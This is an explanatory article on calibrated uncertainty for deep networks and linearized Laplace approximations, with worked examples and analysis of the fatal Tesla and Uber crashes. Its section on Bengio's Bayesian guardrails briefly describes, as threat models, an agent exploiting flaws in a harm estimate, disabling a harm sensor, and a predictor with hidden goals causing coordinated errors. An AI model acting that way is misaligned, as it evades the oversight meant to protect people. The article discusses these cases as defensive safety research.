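# Linearized Bayesian Models for Uncertainty in Deep Networks, and the Case That Safe AI Needs Calibrated Uncertainty

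## What does it mean for a neural network to know what it does not know?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how much trust a prediction deserves. When a neural network makes a diagnosis from a medical scan, for example, uncertainty quantification tries to give the diagnosis a number that is high when the network is likely to be wrong. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes the goal as systems that "know what they don't know". Much of the technical work replaces this metaphor with quantities that someone can compute and check.

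*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) opens by claiming that quantifying epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from limited data or knowledge, is "a requirement for safe adoption of AI in mission-critical settings". Much of the interest in the subject rests on this claim. The paper then studies methods that replace a trained network with a simpler model, linear in the network's weights, and apply Bayesian statistics to that model. Judging whether the requirement is real, and whether linearization meets it, requires distinguishing a few terms that sound alike but mean different things.

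### Weights, losses and softmax

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. We write it as $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input (the pixels of a scan, say) and $w$ is the full list of weights. Training searches for weights that make a loss small. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs match the known answers. In classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, summed over the training examples. The search ends at one setting, $\hat{w}$, and the finished network contains no record of the other settings that would have fitted the data about as well.

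To get probabilities, a classifier first computes a raw score $f_c$ for each class $c$ and then applies the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, so they look like degrees of confidence. Suppose a network that sorts scans into three diseases produces the scores 8, 2 and 1. Softmax gives the first disease 99.7%. The scores −2, −8 and −9 also give 99.7%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The second set may be lower because the scan matches all three diseases poorly, but the probabilities would not show this.

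Rudner and Toner give the example of a zip-code reader that meets a page with a bug splattered across it. The ten digits must share a total probability of one, which leaves no room for "none of the above". An eleventh class would help little, since developers rarely have training examples that cover everything that is not a digit. Nor does training make the scores trustworthy on ordinary inputs. It aims mainly at correct labels, and a score of 99.9% need not be right more often than a score of 95%. (The usual loss does punish confident mistakes on the training data, as Rudner and Toner concede in a note, but this doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities.)

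The splattered page is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike those in the training data. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a self-driving car trained on San Francisco roads encounters a distribution shift in a Boston winter. Engineers can prepare for snow if they think of it beforehand, but shifts that nobody anticipated are harder to handle.

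### The blurred scan and the unfamiliar scanner

Eye clinics provide an example of the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, trained a system on 14,884 three-dimensional scans of the retina to recommend how urgently a patient needs a specialist. Some scans contained regions too unclear to determine the type of tissue from the image. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcomes themselves, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it.

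The same team also collected scans from another manufacturer's machine, whose images differ markedly from those of the first. A network trained only on scans from the first machine may misread even a perfectly sharp scan from the second, because its training data didn't show how tissue looks in those images. That uncertainty is epistemic, and more data can reduce it. De Fauw and colleagues reduced it by retraining the part of their system that maps tissue, and the system's referrals remained accurate.

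A network can become much less accurate when its images come from a different scanner. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* tested this with a network that graded abnormal cells on tissue slides. When the scanner changed, the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderate abnormality and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severe. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared several large pathology models and found that some lost accuracy when the scanner changed, while two, TITAN and UNI-v2, remained highly accurate. A hospital therefore can't predict whether its network will fail just from knowing that the scanner is new, so a warning signal from the network would be useful.

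Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, but the scanner case shows that it matters which data. Young (2026) proves this with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A learner can make observations in two places, but all its training data come from the first, where every label is a fair coin flip. At the second place, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on the first. The learner's uncertainty about the second place stays at one bit no matter how many coin flips it collects, but a single observation at the second place removes it. Similarly, another ten thousand scans from the old machine may not improve performance on the new one.

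The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a second type of image might show what is unclear in the blurred scan. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats the division as a modeling convention, not a property of the data. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. A better instrument or a second test helps with the blurred scan, while the unfamiliar scanner calls for new training data or a human reader.

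### A spread over models

Bayesian statistics gives epistemic uncertainty a precise form. Instead of one setting of the weights it works with a probability distribution over all settings. The prior $p(w)$ says which weights are plausible before any data arrive; a common choice is a bell curve centered on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the training data $D$ under given weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after taking the training data into account:

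$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

For a new input $x$, the predictive distribution averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that only two weight settings remain and they are equally probable. On scan A, both give a 50% chance of disease. On scan B, one gives 95% and the other 5%. The average is 50% for both scans. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for an even chance between two outcomes, so both averaged predictions have an entropy of 1 bit. On scan A, each setting's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. On scan B, each setting's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the settings.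 This remainder is called the mutual information between prediction and weights, and it is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary training would have picked one of the two settings, and the network would have predicted either 95% or 5% on scan B with no sign of the disagreement.

Not all researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the plausible models disagree. *Position* (2025), a critique of the aleatoric–epistemic split in work on language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, which make contradictory predictions with complete certainty. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by disagreement, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain plausible. A third approach measures how well the training data support the prediction. Linearized Bayesian models use the first approach, since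 their error bars come from the spread of predictions across the posterior.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network. The denominator $p(D)$ is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and no formula solves it because the network's output depends on its weights in a complicated, nonlinear way. Brute force is also infeasible, since trying just ten values for each of a thousand weights would take $10^{1000}$ evaluations, and current networks have millions or billions of weights. Sampling methods can approach the true posterior with a great deal of computation. Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from the reference results such methods produce, partly because the posterior has many separate peaks and a method that explores only one tends to understate the uncertainty.

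Linear models are attractive because they largely avoid the problem. When a model is linear in its weights and has a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the integrals have exact solutions. However, these solutions are only approximate for the network that the linear model stands in for.

### Checking probabilities against outcomes

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among retinal scans to which a calibrated system gives an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten are in fact diseased. The most common measure of departures from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

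$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine pictures that a classifier labels as cat, dog or toad. Its confidence in the chosen label was 0.58, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.85 on the six pictures it got right, and 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92 on the three it got wrong. With five bins of equal width, two stay empty and three fill up:

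| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.2) / 9, or about 0.104. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. Most of the error comes from the top bin, because of a single confident mistake. Nine predictions are far too few for a serious estimate, and the result also depends on the number of bins. Using ten bins instead of five raises it to about 0.18.

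Negative log-likelihood (NLL) can be computed without sorting predictions into bins. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and lower is better. In Pavlovic's example, the classifier gave a dog only a 4% chance of being a dog, which adds 3.2 to the sum, while a cat correctly labeled with 78% confidence adds 0.25. NLL therefore penalizes confident errors heavily, and it is lower when predictions are informative as well as calibrated.

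The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well a score separates two groups. For OOD detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* reports an AUROC of 1 on prostate scans, using average mutual information as the score. This result covers one network and one set of unfamiliar scans, and other kinds of shift may be much harder to detect.

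### Why calibration and epistemic uncertainty are different things

Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, while epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026) write in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* that calibration and uncertainty quantification "answer related but different questions", and a method can do well on either while failing at the other.

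A predictor can easily be calibrated without accounting for epistemic uncertainty at all. If one patient in ten has a disease, a program that ignores the scan and prints "10%" for everyone is perfectly calibrated on that population. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that any predictor that always outputs the overall frequencies satisfies the formal definition of calibration. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose a network gives 30% to a large group of patients, half of whom have a true risk of 10% and half of 50%. The network is calibrated because the group's average risk is 30%, but it is wrong by 20 percentage points about every patient. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) classifies such errors as epistemic because they come from grouping together cases that a better model would distinguish.

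Adjusting the probabilities afterwards does not fix this. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all the raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. It can improve calibration on familiar inputs, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that this general kind of recalibration does not show a decision maker how far a particular prediction may be from the truth. Temperature scaling also does not protect against a change of scanner, since the held-out data came from the old one.

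The reverse failure is to have a spread over models, but one of the wrong size. Multiplying every uncertainty score by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But error bars ten times too wide would give a badly wrong figure for how often the truth falls inside them. Deep ensembles, which train several networks separately on the same data and use their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate, can have this problem. Young analyzes two idealized forms of training. In one, disagreement shrinks to zero although the true epistemic uncertainty does not. In the other, where the networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, disagreement is left over from their random starting weights, and its size depends on a setting the engineer chose before training.

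## Why is calibrated uncertainty called a requirement for safe AI?

Uncertainty estimates matter for safety when they change what happens to a prediction. If the uncertainty is low enough, the system acts. If not, it passes the case to a human or a fallback system, which researchers call deferral, selective prediction or abstention. At full strength, the argument that high-stakes systems need such estimates has five premises:

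1. Every deployed system will meet cases that it gets wrong, and its developers cannot find all of them in advance.
2. Some of these errors cost lives or do other grave damage.
3. A cheaper fallback exists. A doctor can read the scan, a car can slow down, and a chatbot can decline to answer.
4. An uncertainty estimate can pick out the dangerous cases before the error does harm.
5. No other safeguard would catch them as well.

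If all five hold, nobody should deploy a system in such settings without an uncertainty estimate.

Developers can't find every failure in advance. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of stop signs, which may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel. Drivers should also ignore a stop sign that is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Testing more cases helps, but a system that passes may still fail in other situations. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls such tests spot checks and therefore proposes judging the risk case by case while the system is running.

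The claim that no other safeguard would do as well is easy to overlook. Without it, the argument shows only that uncertainty estimates help.

### When to hand a case over

Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction costs 100, in whatever units, and referring the case to a specialist costs 5. If $p$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong, acting costs $100p$ on average. Referral is cheaper whenever $100p$ exceeds 5, so the system should refer every case with more than a 5% chance of error. In general, it should refer when

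$$p > \frac{\text{cost of a referral}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

This assumes the specialist is always right. If the specialist is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss from a referral rises to 7, and the threshold rises to 7%.

The system has to rely on its own estimate of $p$. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to a group of cases but is right on only 80% of them. It acts because it estimates an average cost of 1 per case, compared with 5 for referral. Acting actually costs an average of 20 per case, four times the cost of referral. Underconfidence is also wasteful. A model that assigns 90% confidence but is right 99% of the time refers every case, at a cost of 5 each, when acting would have cost an average of 1.

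Even a calibrated model may prevent little harm if it doesn't separate risky cases from safe ones. Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans, and its chance of error is 1% on 900 of them and 50% on the other 100, for an average of 5.9%. If it reports a 5.9% chance of error for every scan, it is calibrated, but its reports don't identify the 100 risky scans.

| Policy | Scans referred | Expected errors | Total cost |
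|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every scan | 0 | 59 | 5,900 |
| Assign every scan the average risk of 5.9% | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Tell the two groups apart | 100 | 9 | 1,400 |

A model that assigns every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but it sends them all to the specialist. Most of the benefit comes from ranking the cases correctly. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, also finds that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

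Higher stakes make the estimate harder to check. If the loss from an error is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that a group of predictions has an error rate no higher than that, a developer would need about 600 test cases with no errors, and those cases would have to resemble those the system handles in use.

### From "likely to be safer" to "a requirement"

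Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 paper is a research agenda that includes calibration as one item among many. They reasoned that human monitors need to know when to trust a system and when to override it, and may cede too much control to it if they can't tell. They also wanted detectors that could trigger a fail-safe on unusual inputs with few false alarms, since operators who hear too many stop responding. They considered calibration harder on data unlike the training data.

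Models are "likely to be safer if they can appropriately express uncertainty", according to *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*, a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that accompanies Rudner and Toner's 2024 brief for the center. The summary's reasons are that people would rely less on wrong outputs and that systems would take fewer harmful actions in unusual circumstances. In the brief, Rudner and Toner hope for systems that are useful where they perform well and harmless where they don't. A doctor, for example, would treat a scan with a 30% chance of disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, even though a classifier would label neither as diseased.

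Rudner and Toner are cautious about whether existing methods can provide calibrated uncertainty. Developers can train a network to report high uncertainty on a second dataset, but the training may not carry over to data from a hospital with different equipment. The members of an ensemble may all give the same wrong answer. Conformal prediction, which produces ranges that contain the truth at a chosen rate, is mathematically guaranteed to work only if the data in use come from the same process as the training data. Exact Bayesian inference would guarantee accurate uncertainty, but the approximations that large networks need lose the guarantee. Linearized models are approximations too, so they also lose it. Rudner and Toner conclude that researchers have to rely on carefully designed empirical tests. They describe uncertainty estimates as an "additional safety layer" and warn against a false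 sense of confidence, since a model may be confident and wrong about something nobody anticipated.

By 2025, researchers were using stronger words. Rabanser calls the ability to recognize and respond to uncertainty "essential" as systems begin to make real-world decisions. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, see a growing consensus that accurate uncertainty estimates are "vital" to reliability. The word "essential" in their title refers more specifically to AI that represents ignorance separately, with tools such as credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. Their example is drawing a card from an unknown deck, which may have missing cards, duplicates or jokers. A Bayesian has to put a single probability distribution over the possible decks, and the result may look much the same whether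 it reflects weak evidence or none. By their standard, a linearized Bayesian model falls short even if its calculations are exact, because it produces a single posterior.

Wilson and colleagues (2026) go furthest, calling such estimates a requirement and the current inability to quantify uncertainty accurately a "roadblock" to using deep networks in mission-critical settings. They mean a requirement of good engineering, not of law. The claim motivates their paper, but their experiments compare ways of computing uncertainty and don't measure whether systems with uncertainty estimates cause less harm. CSET's milder wording needs only the first four premises, while "requirement" also needs the fifth, that other safeguards would not do as well. Accident investigations may provide evidence on that premise.

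### What investigators found after two fatal crashes

Self-driving cars are a common example in this literature. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two early fatal crashes and stated a probable cause for each.

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S traveling at 74 mph on Autopilot hit the side of a truck that was turning left across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It adds that Autopilot's design let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

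The NTSB doesn't list missing uncertainty estimates as a cause, and it's unclear that they would have helped. The car's data showed no sign that it had detected any object before the impact, so there was apparently no detection whose uncertainty it could have estimated. Its collision warning and emergency braking were meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the investigators concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". A monitor that judged the whole scene unfamiliar might have reacted, but the investigators recommended a simpler measure: preventing such systems from operating on roads they weren't built for. Tesla had advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access highways but did not enforce the restriction, although the car had the location and map data to check it.

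The second crash comes closer to supporting the argument. On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never settled on what she was:

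| Seconds before impact | Label | System's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Did not place her in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Switched between "stationary" and "moving along the next lane" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 1.5 | Other | Planned to steer around her |
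| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognized an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the label changed, the system discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary maneuvers.

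The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone. The contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's own actions, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Again, missing uncertainty estimates are not on the list. But the changing labels were a visible sign of uncertainty, and no rule made the car drive more cautiously in response. The car was about 240 feet away when the labels began to alternate, and at its speed it needed roughly 140 feet to stop within Uber's braking limits. A rule such as "slow down when an object's label keeps changing" might have saved the pedestrian, but it might also have made the cars brake constantly. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the investigation doesn't show how often labels changed on harmless trips.

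Other safeguards could also have prevented this crash or made it less severe. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react. Volvo, which built the car, ran simulations suggesting that its standard emergency braking might have avoided or softened the collision, but Uber had switched that system off to avoid possible radar interference. After the crash, Uber turned it back on, kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and phased out the braking delay. None of these changes requires a calibrated probability. The two crashes are good evidence that deployed systems misjudge some cases, and that the errors can be fatal, but they do little to show that only uncertainty estimates could have caught those errors.

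### Uncertainty about how the world works

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different use of Bayesian uncertainty, for AI agents that act in the world. It describes a guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. That probability depends on how the world works, which nobody knows for certain, so the guardrail uses many theories, each a complete probabilistic account of how the observations come about.

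They compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly foresees harm. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but some members' theories fit the evidence badly. Bengio and colleagues therefore weigh pessimism against plausibility. For data $D$ and a proposed action in context $x$, they choose the cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm $H$:

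$$\tilde{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H \mid x, \tau, D)$$

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Under these theories, an action has a 1%, 60% and 90% chance of causing harm, respectively. The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 7.2%, so a guardrail that uses the average and blocks actions above 10% would allow this one. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. The products are 0.009, 0.054 and 0.009, so the second theory is the cautious one. A guardrail that uses this theory's 60% estimate would block the action.

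The proof that this is safe assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the true theory is among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero. With enough data, the true theory will then have the highest posterior. The cautious theory has the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. Since its posterior can't be higher than the true theory's, its probability of harm must be at least as high. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and with too little, the guardrail can underestimate the risk. If the third theory in the example were true, the guardrail would still be using 60% for an action whose real risk is 90%.

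An agent's choices affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent draws. For this case, Bengio and colleagues keep a set of theories that remain plausible and use the highest probability of harm under any of them. A number $\alpha$ controls how implausible a theory can become before the guardrail drops it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this highest value is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, as long as $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability.

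Bengio and colleagues tested this guardrail on a toy problem in which an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and any payoff above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 candidate theories with equal priors, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ near one, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories. At least in this problem, the formal guarantee held only when the guardrail blocked almost everything. They list overcaution among the open problems, along with computing the posterior for realistic theories and stopping an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate.

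The newest version of the proposal is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, including statements about whether an answer would cause harm. If releasing the answer would increase the probability of harm too much compared with withholding it, the system withholds the answer and can trigger a fallback. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the design as a way to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions.

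This is deferral again, but the central theorem addresses a different danger. It shows that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause harm through coordinated errors, as one with hidden goals might. The theorem does not cover errors that result only from too little data or computation, such as a medical network misreading scans from an unfamiliar machine. It also does not address whether the ideal posterior itself would identify the relevant hazards.

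Error bars on one network can't replace a posterior over theories. A linearized model covers different weight settings for the same network, which all predict the same kind of output. Suppose a sensor records whether an action caused harm. One theory predicts the harm itself, and another predicts what the sensor will record. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, and the 2024 guardrail keeps both if $\alpha$ is small enough. If an agent then finds a way to disable the sensor, the first theory can still predict harm. A network trained on the sensor's records gives error bars only for what the sensor will record, and these may be narrow even when the sensor is about to fail.

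### What a method has to do

For deferral to make a system safer, its uncertainty estimate has to meet four conditions:

- It rises on unfamiliar inputs, including kinds that the developers did not anticipate.
- It matches the error rates that occur in use, especially near the threshold where the decision changes.
- It is affordable, which includes arriving in time. The car in Tempe had less than six seconds.
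- It leads to an action that is better than carrying on, such as braking, asking a specialist or withholding an answer.

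## How does linearizing a trained network produce a Gaussian prediction?

A linearized Bayesian model starts from a trained network. It keeps the network's weights and predicted scores, and adds error bars computed from derivatives. An engineer who has the training data can therefore apply it to a downloaded network without retraining. The derivation approximates the distribution over the weights as a Gaussian, and the network as a function that is linear in those weights.

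### A Gaussian at the peak of the posterior

Engineers usually train a network with weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, explain why this makes ordinary training a Bayesian calculation. The penalty equals the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior centered on zero, apart from a constant, and the rest of the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood:

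$$L(w) = -\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid f(x_n; w)) - \log p(w)$$

By Bayes' rule, $L(w)$ is the negative logarithm of the posterior, again apart from a constant. The trained weights $\hat{w}$ minimize the loss, so they maximize the posterior, at least locally, and are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior at this point. The idea dates from the eighteenth century, and MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used it to put error bars on a neural network's weights and outputs. It begins with a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss:

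$$L(w) \approx L(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\hat{w})^\top H\,(w-\hat{w})$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. The first-order term is missing because the slope is zero at a minimum. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat{w},\, H^{-1})$$

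The more steeply the loss rises when a weight moves, the more tightly the data constrain that weight and the narrower the Gaussian is. The approximation describes the posterior only near one peak and ignores its other peaks.

### Why dropping a term makes the network linear

The prior's share of the Hessian is simple. For a Gaussian prior with covariance $S_0$ it is $S_0^{-1}$, the prior precision. The likelihood is harder, because the weights affect it only through the network's outputs. Applying the chain rule twice gives two terms for each training example:

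$$-\nabla^2_w \log p(y \mid f) = J^\top \Lambda J \;-\; \sum_c r_c\, \nabla^2_w f_c$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per weight. The residual $r$ measures the error on that example. In classification it is the label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus the predicted probability. $\Lambda$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. It is $1/\sigma^2$ for regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and $p(1-p)$ for a yes-or-no classifier that predicts probability $p$ (Immer, 2020, *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*).

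The second term requires the second derivatives of the network itself, which take too much computation for a large model. It can also give the Hessian negative eigenvalues if training stopped short of an exact minimum, and then no Gaussian matches the curvature. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) leaves this term out.

One justification is that the residuals are small. Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, note that the GGN is accurate when the network fits its training data well, since the missing term is then close to zero. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, find this unsatisfying. Residuals of exactly zero would require a perfect predictor, which is unrealistic and would be a sign of overfitting. They start from another fact: the second term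 also vanishes if the network is linear in its weights. So they replace the network with its first-order Taylor expansion,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x; w) = f(x; \hat{w}) + J(x)\,(w - \hat{w})$$

At the trained weights $\hat{w}$, this linearized model has the same outputs and Jacobian as the network, and therefore the same $\Lambda$. Its second derivatives are zero everywhere, so its exact Hessian at $\hat{w}$ equals the GGN of the original network. Dropping the second term of the network's Hessian therefore amounts to replacing the network with the linearized model.

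The linearized model is linear only in the weights. As a function of the input $x$ it can still bend as much as the network does, because $J(x)$ comes from the network. Together with a prior and a likelihood it forms a Bayesian generalized linear model (GLM), in which a fixed function such as softmax turns linear scores into probabilities. The posterior covariance of the weights is

$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\sum_n J(x_n)^\top \Lambda_n J(x_n) + S_0^{-1}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

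A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, so the outputs for a new input follow

$$f(x) \mid D \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\bigl(f(x;\hat{w}),\; J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\bigr)$$

The mean of the Gaussian prediction is the original network's output. In regression, the variance of a future observation also includes the noise variance $\sigma^2$. In classification, the Gaussian describes the scores before softmax, not the probabilities after it.

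In the formula for $\Sigma$, a training example that a yes-or-no classifier gets right with 99% confidence has $\Lambda = 0.0099$, compared with 0.25 for one at 50%, so examples classified correctly with high confidence narrow the posterior very little. The labels don't appear in $\Sigma$ for these likelihoods, so a poor fit to the training data doesn't by itself widen the epistemic error bars. The labels affect the error bars only through the trained weights and, in regression, through the noise variance if an engineer estimates it from the residuals.

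### A network with two weights

The whole calculation fits on a page for the network

$$f(x) = b\cdot\text{ReLU}(ax)$$

ReLU, a standard part of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its software with a similar two-weight network. Suppose the trained weights are $a=1$ and $b=2$, the only training point is $x=1$, $y=2$, and the noise variance is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use a Gaussian prior centered on the trained weights instead of on zero, with variance 1 for each weight. The network's output at $x=1$ is exactly 2, so the residual is zero and the trained weights are exactly at the peak of the posterior.

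For positive $x$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $a$ is $bx$ and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $ax$. The Jacobian is therefore $(2x, x)$, which is $(2,1)$ at the training point. Adding the identity matrix for the prior and inverting gives

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

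The variance of the output is $J\Sigma J^\top$:

| Input | Output | Jacobian | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 2 | (2, 1) | 5/6 | 0.91 |
| $x=3$ | 6 | (6, 3) | 7.5 | 2.74 |
| $x=-1$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The linearized output at $x=1$ is $2a+b-2$, so the training point constrains only the combination $2a+b$. The variance of the weights falls from 1 to 1/6 in that direction and stays at 1 in the perpendicular direction. Networks with more weights than data have many directions that the data don't constrain, which is one reason the prior precision matters so much.

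The negative entries in $\Sigma$ mean that if $a$ is higher than its trained value, $b$ is probably lower. These deviations partly cancel, which keeps the error bars narrow at the training point. If $a$ and $b$ had the same variances but were independent, the variance at $x=1$ would be 13/6 instead of 5/6.

At $x=-1$ the method gives zero epistemic uncertainty, although the training data include no negative inputs. The ReLU unit is off there, and a small change to either weight leaves it off, so the output stays at zero and both derivatives are zero. The unit would switch on if $a$ were negative. In the Gaussian posterior, $a$ has mean 1 and variance 1/3, so about 4% of draws are negative, and with those weights the original network would produce a nonzero output at $x=-1$. The linearized model does not capture this because it uses only the derivatives at the trained weights.

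A Jacobian of exactly zero is rare in practice. Most networks have bias terms, constants that training adjusts along with the other weights, and a bias on the output has a derivative of 1 for every input. But adding a bias doesn't fully solve the problem. If the toy network had an output bias that started at zero with the same prior variance, the variance at $x=-1$ would rise to 6/7. The variance at the training point would also be 6/7, so the error bars would be equally wide at a point with data and a point without any.

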